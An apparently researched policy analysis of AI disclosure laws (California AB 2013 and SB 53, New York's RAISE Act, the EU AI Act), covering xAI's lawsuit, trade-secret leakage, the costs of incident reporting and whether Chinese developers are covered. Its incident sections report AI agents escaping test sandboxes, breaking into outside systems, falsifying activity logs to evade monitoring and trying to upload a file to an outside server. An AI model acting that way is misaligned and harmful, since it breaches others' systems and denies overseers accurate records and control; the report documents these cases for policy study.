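OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted disclosures under AB 2013 by mid-January 2026, and neither sued. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. It describes the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and lists the sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's document is longer and follows the statute's list, but Goodwin found that neither company named a specific dataset.

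Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if the Attorney General accepts these documents, xAI will have to explain why complying would hurt it but didn't hurt its competitors. Mondaq calls this comparison a subtext the court didn't fully articulate.

The comparison is weaker if the documents don't comply with the law. Tyler Johnston, a critic of the companies' disclosures, argues that Anthropic's falls short in several places. Anthropic wrote that it trains on "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. It referred readers to its system cards for its data collection dates, but he found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. If California demanded precise answers on all twelve topics, the experience of companies that gave vague ones would be a poor guide to the harm.

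In an informal test, Johnston also gave Claude the statute and asked it to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary laboratory that followed standard practice. Some of its phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. A competitor can't learn much from a document that a chatbot can largely reproduce from the statute and common knowledge.

Copyright litigation has revealed more about Anthropic's data than its AB 2013 disclosure did. Johnston notes that court cases exposed the company's downloading of pirated books from collections such as Books3 and Libgen, none of which appear in its AB 2013 summary. Competitors could have learned about these sources from the court filings, which would have become public even without AB 2013.

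### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the district court paused its own proceedings. In July 2026, California told the appeals court that xAI still hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that competitors could work out which data to gather from an incomplete list of its sources, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the case, argued that the law doesn't appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

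The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

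The Ninth Circuit's climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, partly supports each side. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court blocked a requirement to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, along with all of a separate law on climate-risk disclosures. Training-data disclosures seem closer to reports of a company's own emissions, because they concern the developer's own product. The risk assessments in SB 53 may be closer to the climate-risk disclosures, so even if xAI loses, SB 53 might not survive a free-speech challenge.

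### What the case leaves undecided

The March ruling was preliminary, and it concerned how xAI had argued its case. Bernal didn't decide whether a precise list of xAI's datasets would be a trade secret, or whether California could force xAI to publish one without paying for it.

The ruling also offers little evidence about what rivals could learn from SB 53 disclosures, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to describe their training data. It also lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve that reduces the law's exposure to takings claims. A developer that can redact a secret from a document has trouble arguing that publishing the document destroys the secret.

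That protection is untested. The Attorney General could argue that a company had redacted more than necessary, but no such dispute appears to have reached a court. Until one does, nobody knows whether a developer could redact, for example, every numerical result from a dangerous-capability test by arguing that the numbers would help competitors.

Laws that demand more detail would face a harder legal test. Under the Takings Clause, a regulation that eliminates all of a property's economic value may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the property, and what kind of action the government took. According to Musser, courts have struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once, in a case about a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The two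 judges in the majority disagreed about the reason.

The timing of AB 2013 helps xAI argue that it didn't expect to have to make these disclosures. The company started assembling datasets in the spring of 2023, and legislators didn't introduce the bill until January 2024. A developer that starts training a model today can't make this argument, so it will matter less as older models go out of use.

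### Other ways that rivals learn

Even without disclosure laws, a foreign laboratory has several better sources of information about American models.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives a laboratory material it can use directly, which no system card provides. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly built its R1 model this way, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The firm compares R1's reported training cost of about $6 million with more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5. That comparison overstates the power of distillation, because the $6 million covers only the extra computing for training, while the $2 billion covers development. OpenAI's allegation also isn't proof, and DeepSeek would still have needed its own skill and computing power. But the sums at stake are far larger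 than anything a rival could save by reading a safety framework.

Suppose a mandated report saved a rival $1 million in experiments, which seems a high estimate for most of the documents described above. If the rival spent $200 million a year on development, the saving would be 0.5 percent of its budget and, by the conversion used earlier for compliance costs, would advance its work by about a day. If distillation saved it 1 percent of the cost reported for ChatGPT-5, that would be $20 million, or 20 times as much.

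Musser writes that AI progress comes mostly from better data curation, spending on computing power, management techniques and technical know-how, rather than from patentable inventions. Experienced employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads, including which experiments failed. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 for allegedly stealing trade secrets related to Grok. It also sued OpenAI over information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought with them. A federal judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The dismissal shows how hard it is to prove that a secret moved with an employee, but a company could still learn from hiring a rival's staff.

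Some developers voluntarily publish research and model weights that reveal much more than any of these laws requires. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its architecture and run any test on it. Developers can also choose to publish less, as Meta did when it released Llama 4 without a technical report.

A public risk report contains neither a model's weights, which would give a thief a working model, nor its training code, which would give a thief much of the method.

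Leakage from a mandate can still do harm, because a rival can combine sources. A foreign laboratory might learn from a former employee that a technique exists and from a system card that it worked. But what most public documents under SB 53 add to other sources would probably save a rival only days, and often no time at all. The estimate would be higher for a law that made developers name their datasets or explain how they filter them.

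### Confidential filings as a target for spies

Documents that only regulators see are a more serious worry than public ones. The EU's AI Office collects unredacted frameworks and Model Reports, and under the FRONTIER Act the US Commerce Department would receive the passages that American developers redact. Confidentiality rules stop officials from publishing these files but don't prevent theft, so a foreign intelligence service could learn something about all the leading developers by breaking into one office.

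Filing a document with a regulator gives spies a second place to steal it from. As a hypothetical example, suppose a spy has a 10 percent chance of stealing a document from the developer in a given year and, independently, a 5 percent chance of stealing it from the regulator. The chance of at least one theft is 14.5 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), so the filing adds 4.5 percentage points. The increase would be larger if the regulator's security were weaker than the developer's. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, for example, go to an agency whose main job is responding to disasters.

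Data stolen from the regulator would also be worth less than data stolen from the developer. An intruder in the developer's network might take the model's weights or code, which no regulator collects under these laws. The most useful technical document in the European system is the standard form describing each model, but the AI Office receives it only on request and need not hold every company's form at once.

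California restricts access to the internal-use summaries, but officials can still pass incident and employee reports to other parts of government, and each transfer creates another copy that someone could steal or mishandle. No theft of a frontier developer's filing appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that the confidentiality rules work, because most of these filings have existed for a year or less and an agency might not notice a careful intruder.

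Compensation would be a poor remedy for disclosed trade secrets because it wouldn't make the information secret again. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data that companies had given to a federal agency, the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property. Musser explains that where the statute guaranteed secrecy, the agency couldn't use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without paying the company. An AI developer might bring a similar claim if a regulator broke a promise of confidentiality, but the ruling would be of no obvious use against a foreign thief.

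A regulator can reduce the risk by keeping less information. It could, for instance, read the most sensitive test results at the developer's offices and keep only its conclusions. But it would then have less evidence if it later wanted to show that a developer had misled it.

### Proposals to disclose internal use

Information about how developers use unreleased models is the information covered by these laws that would most clearly be new to competitors. A competitor can't buy access to such a model and may not know it exists. SB 53 keeps the summaries of risks from internal use confidential, but New York's RAISE Act 2.0 and Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act would make developers report more about the research and development that AI systems do.

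A rival could gain more from these reports if they describe methods rather than just results. If a developer disclosed that AI systems wrote half of its research code, a competitor would learn something about the developer's progress, but not how to match it. If the developer also explained how it divides a project among AI agents and catches their mistakes, a competitor could try the same arrangement within weeks, without new data or a new model. That explanation might be more valuable to a competitor than anything developers must now publish.

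A legislature could keep the methods in a confidential filing and publish only broad figures, perhaps several months later. The delay would make the figures less useful to rivals, but also to anyone who wanted to respond to a sudden acceleration. Existing redaction rules might protect the methods in a public report, since a working method can be a trade secret, but no court has decided how much of such a report a developer could remove.

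## What it costs a developer to report an incident

Rivals learn little from an incident report about how to build a better model, but the report can lead to investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. A developer may face all of these even if it doesn't report the incident, because victims, employees or outside researchers can reveal it.

### Two companies with the same incident

Suppose two developers each have a model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another firm's systems. Each developer spends $100 million on repairs and stops training for two weeks. The first reports the incident within days and loses $30 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts. The second stays silent until a newspaper reveals the incident four months later. It loses $50 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts, because customers and regulators also resent the silence.

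Both companies bear the cost of the repairs and the two lost weeks equally, so the incident caused those costs. Disclosure accounts only for the difference between $30 million and $50 million, so in this example it saved the first company $20 million.

But the newspaper might never have found out. If the second company had a 40 percent chance of exposure, its expected loss from staying silent was $20 million, and reporting would have cost it $10 million more. The net cost of reporting is *D* − *pL*, where *D* is the loss after a prompt report, *L* is the loss after exposure and *p* is the chance of exposure. With these figures, reporting saves money only if the chance of exposure is above 60 percent.

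SB 53's penalty barely changes this calculation. Even if exposure always led to the maximum $1 million fine for failing to report, a 40 percent chance of exposure would add only $400,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. A reporting duty therefore costs a developer the most, and helps the public the most, when nobody outside the company would otherwise notice the incident.

### How the incidents of 2026 became public

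Hugging Face detected a break-in, stopped it and announced the breach on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July. The breach was already public by then, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own role, and investigators might have discovered that anyway. Its announcement therefore probably caused only a small part of the trouble that followed.

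Anthropic had more choice than OpenAI about whether to report. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic published the finding on 30 July.

OpenAI's other incidents came out more slowly. According to Pho's article in Mission Local, a Reuters report in September tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. This is the closest real case to the second company in the example, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so the harm from the four-month silence can't be isolated.

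| Incident | Who made it public | When | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI then identified the cause | 16 and 21 July | No, according to the state |
| Another unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site | OpenAI | 20 July | Apparently not |
| Claude models gained access to three organisations | Anthropic | 30 July | Apparently not |
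| Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Meta | By September | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters | September | Apparently not |
| OpenAI agents interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites | OpenAI | Late September | Apparently not |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, including at Hugging Face | California's Attorney General, after OpenAI told his office | 16 November | No public ruling on most of them |

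NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the total in the last row was higher than any figure that OpenAI had given the public or that outside researchers had found. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that some of the incidents allegedly involved foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

Even the voluntary disclosures came in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff revealed in early August that the models had collaborated. Fuller accounts followed on 26 August, including one from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. A company that discloses voluntarily can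 limit its losses by setting such terms, but a regulator with the power to demand records does not have to accept them.

### Whether SB 53 required any of these reports

Kumayama, Levi and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. Two of them, loss of control over a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, count only if they cause death or injury. Published accounts of the 2026 cases describe no deaths or injuries, which rules out both.

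The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Hugging Face attack resembled one of the law's examples, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But a catastrophic risk also has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.

The fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, requires no injury and is harder to dismiss. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception to subvert monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and KQED treats that exclusion as covering OpenAI's evaluation. But OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so it is not obvious that the exclusion applies.

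California's Office of Emergency Services read the law more narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR's account of the falsified logs came out more than two weeks later, so Snow may not have known about them. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the deception provision applied. A court would have to decide whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the state could reasonably argue that it didn't.

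OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face was voluntary under the state's reading of SB 53, and the announcements by Anthropic and Meta probably were too. Senator Wiener says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident.

SB 53 apparently did not require these disclosures, so the trouble that followed them is poor evidence of the law's cost to developers. A report under SB 53 would also have revealed much less. OpenAI published a detailed technical report, whereas the state asks for only four brief facts on its form. The public cannot request reports filed under SB 53, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies.

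### Reports filed with California

California has not published a count of the critical safety incidents that developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes its confidential reporting portal in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* but does not say how many reports it has received. The state's register of agency reports lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027 and not yet filed (Cal OES, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

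The true number of reportable incidents may well be zero. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's incident thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with it.

A count of zero incidents in the January summary would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no qualifying incident happened, that companies missed one, or that they read the definition narrowly. Members of the public can also submit reports, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, but the agency is only required to review those from developers.

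### Investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI began to face legal consequences within weeks of its July announcement. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Members of Congress also asked for records, but Mission Local reports that they got little.

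California's subpoena came at the end of September, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected activity on websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face attack before that disclosure, so it may have widened his inquiry without causing it.

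Bonta's lawsuit in November drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, which made his case easier to prepare. Without them, he would still have had Hugging Face's account, the findings of outside researchers and his power to demand documents. According to the Los Angeles Times, his main accusation is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Because that accusation is about the incident itself, OpenAI could have faced it however the facts emerged.

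Bonta also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. In his complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, notified affected organisations and published an independent report. No court has tested these claims. If Bonta is right, saying so little added to OpenAI's legal trouble, much as silence did for the second company in the example.

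Other companies could still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. OpenAI already complains that California has singled it out. If regulators pursue only the companies that come forward, voluntary disclosure puts those companies at a disadvantage. A mandate reduces that disadvantage among the developers it covers, because their domestic rivals must report too.

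Anthropic has fared better so far. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, but he has sued only OpenAI. Anthropic's quick disclosure may have helped, but the much larger number of incidents at OpenAI explains the difference at least as well.

The fines are easier to estimate than the other costs. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. If it instead counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the total for a million people would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI also faces suits unrelated to these incidents. Eight states sued it in October over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

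Only the legal risk that disclosure adds is a cost of reporting. Suppose the California suit cost OpenAI $200 million, and OpenAI's disclosures raised the chance of such a suit from 60 to 80 percent. The expected cost of disclosing would be $40 million, or 0.2 percent of $20 billion in revenue. That equals about 11 hours of progress under the conversion used for compliance costs. The probabilities are guesses, and a suit that cost ten times as much would raise the figure to four or five days.

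### Pauses, customers and foreign rivals

A pause in research can set a developer back more than a fine would. OpenAI temporarily stopped some frontier work and slowed some of its training while it assessed new safeguards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. A company that kept the incident secret would have needed much the same repairs, unless it was willing to risk another escape.

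In one case, OpenAI had already paused the model that posted to GitHub before it told the public about it, so publicity can't have caused the original pause. Publicity may have lengthened later pauses, since a company under investigation has reason to be cautious about restarting. If it added three days to a two-week pause, disclosure would account for a loss of 2.5 percent of a four-month lead, far more than the time needed to prepare the report.

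A confidential report would create less of this pressure, because customers and journalists wouldn't see it. Officials might still press the company to keep its models offline, but SB 53's reporting section doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to order a pause.

Lost customers are harder to measure. A business worried about OpenAI's agents could cancel a contract, delay a purchase or limit what the agents can access, and only a cancellation would be visible as a lost customer. A fast-growing company can also lose sales to an incident and still report record revenue. A better test would compare renewal rates before and after each disclosure, separately for customers who gave agents access to their systems, but developers don't usually publish these figures.

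OpenAI's security business, at least, kept operating. The Vanguard USA reported in November that the company had opened its GPT-6 Cyber model to a group of security customers after the model found 81 new flaws in Firefox. Some buyers may have taken the Hugging Face attack as proof of what OpenAI's models could do.

No foreign developer has visibly gained from the disclosures, though customers can switch suppliers without announcing it. A worried American customer could move to Anthropic or Google, which would leave the US lead intact. Chinese models also raise security concerns. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA. Alibaba suffered some reputational damage without reporting anything itself, because another company revealed the problem.

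### What a wider reporting duty would cost

OpenAI's response to its own incidents suggests it considers more disclosure bearable. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favour transparency even when unsure whether an event was significant. It may also have made the promise because it expected outsiders to find the incidents anyway, or because it wanted to impress the officials investigating it.

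The company's position on state law had also changed. In an August letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that Chinese companies would ignore American state laws and benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their US competitors. A year later it asked California to extend SB 53. Diario TI calls this a change of emphasis, because the letter objected to differing state rules in general and did not mention SB 53.

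OpenAI wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, and Anthropic's three cases probably do. The model that posted to GitHub would fit only if it had also bypassed someone else's security. In the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, however, OpenAI asks developers to look for such incidents but does not say they must report them.

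A developer that doesn't look for incidents can avoid a reporting deadline that starts at discovery. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If reports lead to lawsuits, a reporting duty alone gives companies a reason to monitor less. A duty to monitor would remove that option, but developers would have to pay for the engineers and computing power.

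The paperwork for a broader duty would cost little by comparison. If OpenAI had to report 80 incidents and spent 20 staff-hours on each, it would spend 1,600 hours, or $632,000 at the contract engineer's rate of $395 an hour. The state would also need people to read the reports, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

Legal exposure would remain the larger cost. SB 53's reporting section doesn't stop the Attorney General from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. During an investigation, OpenAI gave Attorney General Bonta's office its count of more than 80 losses of control, and he published the count in his complaint. A legislature could bar the state from using a prompt report against the company that filed it, but still let officials sue over the incident using other evidence. This would reduce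 *D* in the earlier formula without reducing *L*, so a company would have more reason to report an incident that nobody else had noticed.

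## Which foreign rivals face the same duties

Extending California's incident reporting would put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign rivals only if those rivals escaped the same duty. None of the disclosure laws exempts foreign companies, but OpenAI warned Governor Newsom in August 2025 that Chinese companies would ignore American state laws. The Chinese models whose size is known were trained with too little computing power for the American frontier laws to cover them, and the same would be true if an American company had trained them.

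### Where each law applies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a "person who has trained" a large enough model, or has started training one. It sets no condition on where the developer is based, where it trained the model or where its users live. Read literally, the bill covers a company in Hangzhou that trained such a model, even if the company has never had a user in California.

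A court would probably require some connection to California, because the state's courts presume that a statute doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the Legislature clearly meant it to. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that the laws of California, New York and Illinois each cover, in practice, any developer whose models people in that state can use. That is a sensible reading, although California's definition doesn't mention access.

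The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A Chinese chatbot that New Yorkers can use meets this condition. An open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) probably meets it too if a New York bank runs the model on its own servers, even if the bank has never dealt with the developer. The law covers companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a laboratory belonging to the Chinese government could argue that it is exempt.

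New York's ownership statement might bother some Chinese companies more than a safety report would. A privately held large developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A developer whose ultimate parent is publicly traded lists only holders of 50 percent or more.

| Law | Does the developer's location matter? | Does it matter where people use the model? | Size test |
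|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Not in the text, though a court might require a link to California | More than 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, unless the developer built it in New York | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, on Crowell & Moring's reading | Same |
| California AB 2013 | No | Yes, it must be available to Californians | None |
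| EU AI Act | No | Yes, the developer must place it on the EU market | None for the basic duties; 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission, for the strictest |

AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, covers developers of any size, so it applies to DeepSeek's chatbot as well as ChatGPT. California does not appear to have enforced the law against any Chinese developer.

### Chinese models and the computing thresholds

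Anyone can estimate the computing used to train a model if its developer publishes the number of active parameters (*N*), meaning those used to process each token, and the number of tokens in the training data (*D*). The usual approximation is 6 × *N* × *D*. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

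The table applies the same formula to figures that the other developers published.

| Developer | Model | Estimated FLOP | Share of US threshold | Share of EU threshold | Group revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | 33% | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% | 48% | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% | 30% | Unknown |
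| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (December 2025) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2% | 24% | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 (February 2026) | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% | 68% | Almost certainly not in 2025 |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

These estimates cover only the main training run. The laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but V3 would cross the American threshold only if those stages had used about 29 times as much computing as the main run. The estimates leave out the companies' newer models, which is a larger gap because those models may have used much more computing.

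Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, is harder to classify. Alibaba said the model had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but did not say how many parameters were active at once. The model would pass the European threshold with about 46 billion active parameters, which is plausible for its size. It would need about 463 billion to pass the American one, which is much less likely.

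Zhipu's releases give a rough idea of how quickly this could change. Its GLM-4.5 model, from July 2025, took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its training compute grew by about 55 percent in six and a half months. At that pace, the company would have crossed the European threshold around August 2026 and would cross the American one in mid-2029. At the fivefold yearly growth used earlier to convert costs into delays, the dates would be May 2026 and late 2027. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but Chinese developers are probably reaching the EU's strictest duties well before the American ones.

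Few American models exceeded SB 53's thresholds at first either. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted only three models above them before the law took effect, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those will probably be Chinese.

### The revenue threshold

Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi each have annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars or more. SB 53 counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so Xiaomi's phone sales would make it a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model above 10^26 FLOP.

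Zhipu reported revenue of 312 million yuan, or about $43 million, for 2024. Even with a large enough model, it would face only California's lighter duties, which carry no fine. It would have to increase its 2024 revenue more than elevenfold to qualify as a large developer.

DeepSeek's status as a large developer under SB 53 could depend on the revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager. The law counts companies under common control as affiliates, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls both. Suppose High-Flyer managed $10 billion and charged 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains. It would earn $600 million in a year when its funds rose by 25 percent, which would make DeepSeek a large developer, but only $100 million in a flat year, which probably wouldn't. Moonshot publishes no accounts. Alibaba has held a large minority stake in Moonshot, but Alibaba's revenue would count only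 if that stake gave it control.

### How a capable model stays below the threshold

A developer can save computing power by activating only part of a model for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. If it had used all of them, the same training run would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much, and exceeded the European threshold.

Methods also improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A developer one year behind would escape the American laws but not the European presumption of systemic risk, while one three years behind would escape both.

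Distillation can save a developer more computing power. SB 53 counts only the computing power the developer itself used, so when a developer trains on the answers of someone else's stronger model, the computing that went into that model doesn't seem to count. New York's original bill would have counted some distilled models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version conforms to California's law on which models are covered. California's definition has no distillation rule. Dropping the rule spared American start-ups, but it also removed the provision most likely to apply to a Chinese laboratory copying an American model.

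A developer can also make a model more useful after training by having it run longer on each answer. This doesn't bring the developer closer to the thresholds, which count the computing used for training.

European regulators can avoid these problems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that the EU can directly designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. California has no such power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions to keep up with the frontier. If the Legislature then raised the computing threshold, Chinese developers that had just crossed it could fall outside the law again. Replacing the threshold with a measure of model ability would bring more of them under the law.

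### Who has signed the EU code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, none of them Chinese.

| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and 11 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
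| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu |

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI even though it had asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. As a French company selling in Europe, it would have had to follow the Act anyway. American developers therefore have little reason to complain that Europe treats them worse than their European rivals, although Mistral could still fall outside the American laws if its models use less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

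xAI's partial signature reflects its view that the rest of the code is "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission expects xAI to meet its transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means. Companies that don't sign forgo the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters (2025) reported. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

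A Chinese developer that hasn't signed the code may still be complying with the Act, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline for signing and lets companies show compliance in other ways. The missing signatures show only that Chinese developers haven't chosen to use the code for this, as most of their rivals have.

### What companies that don't sign must do

A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must still produce the documentation, copyright policy and training summary that the AI Act requires. If its model poses systemic risk, it must also notify the European Commission and meet the Act's safety duties. A company based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there.

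Open-weight developers get a partial exemption, which helps the many Chinese companies that release their weights. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that the transparency requirements don't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. An open-weight developer below 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't have to prepare the technical form for the regulator, but it must still meet the copyright duties and publish a summary of its training content. American open-weight developers get the same exemption.

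The Act also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 all came out before the 2025 date, as did many American models still in use.

A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by staying out of the EU market. Tencent's licences for several of its open-weight Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Such a licence loses the developer customers, and it can't stop someone in Europe from obtaining a copy.

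### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers have disclosure duties at home, but most of what they disclose goes to the state. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to research or internal use, so they have no equivalent of California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

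In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice this covers public chatbots. Officials must review the application before the service can launch, and the review can take months. American developers face no such wait at home, so Chinese law can delay a domestic launch more than SB 53 does.

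Much of the assessment concerns illegal or politically unacceptable content. A February 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard, required companies to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent had to be acceptable. Companies also had to test at least 1,000 of the model's outputs, and 90 percent had to pass. At five minutes per check, these 5,000 samples alone would take about 417 hours. The Commerce Department's estimate for its abandoned reporting rule implied an average of at least 333 hours per company per year.

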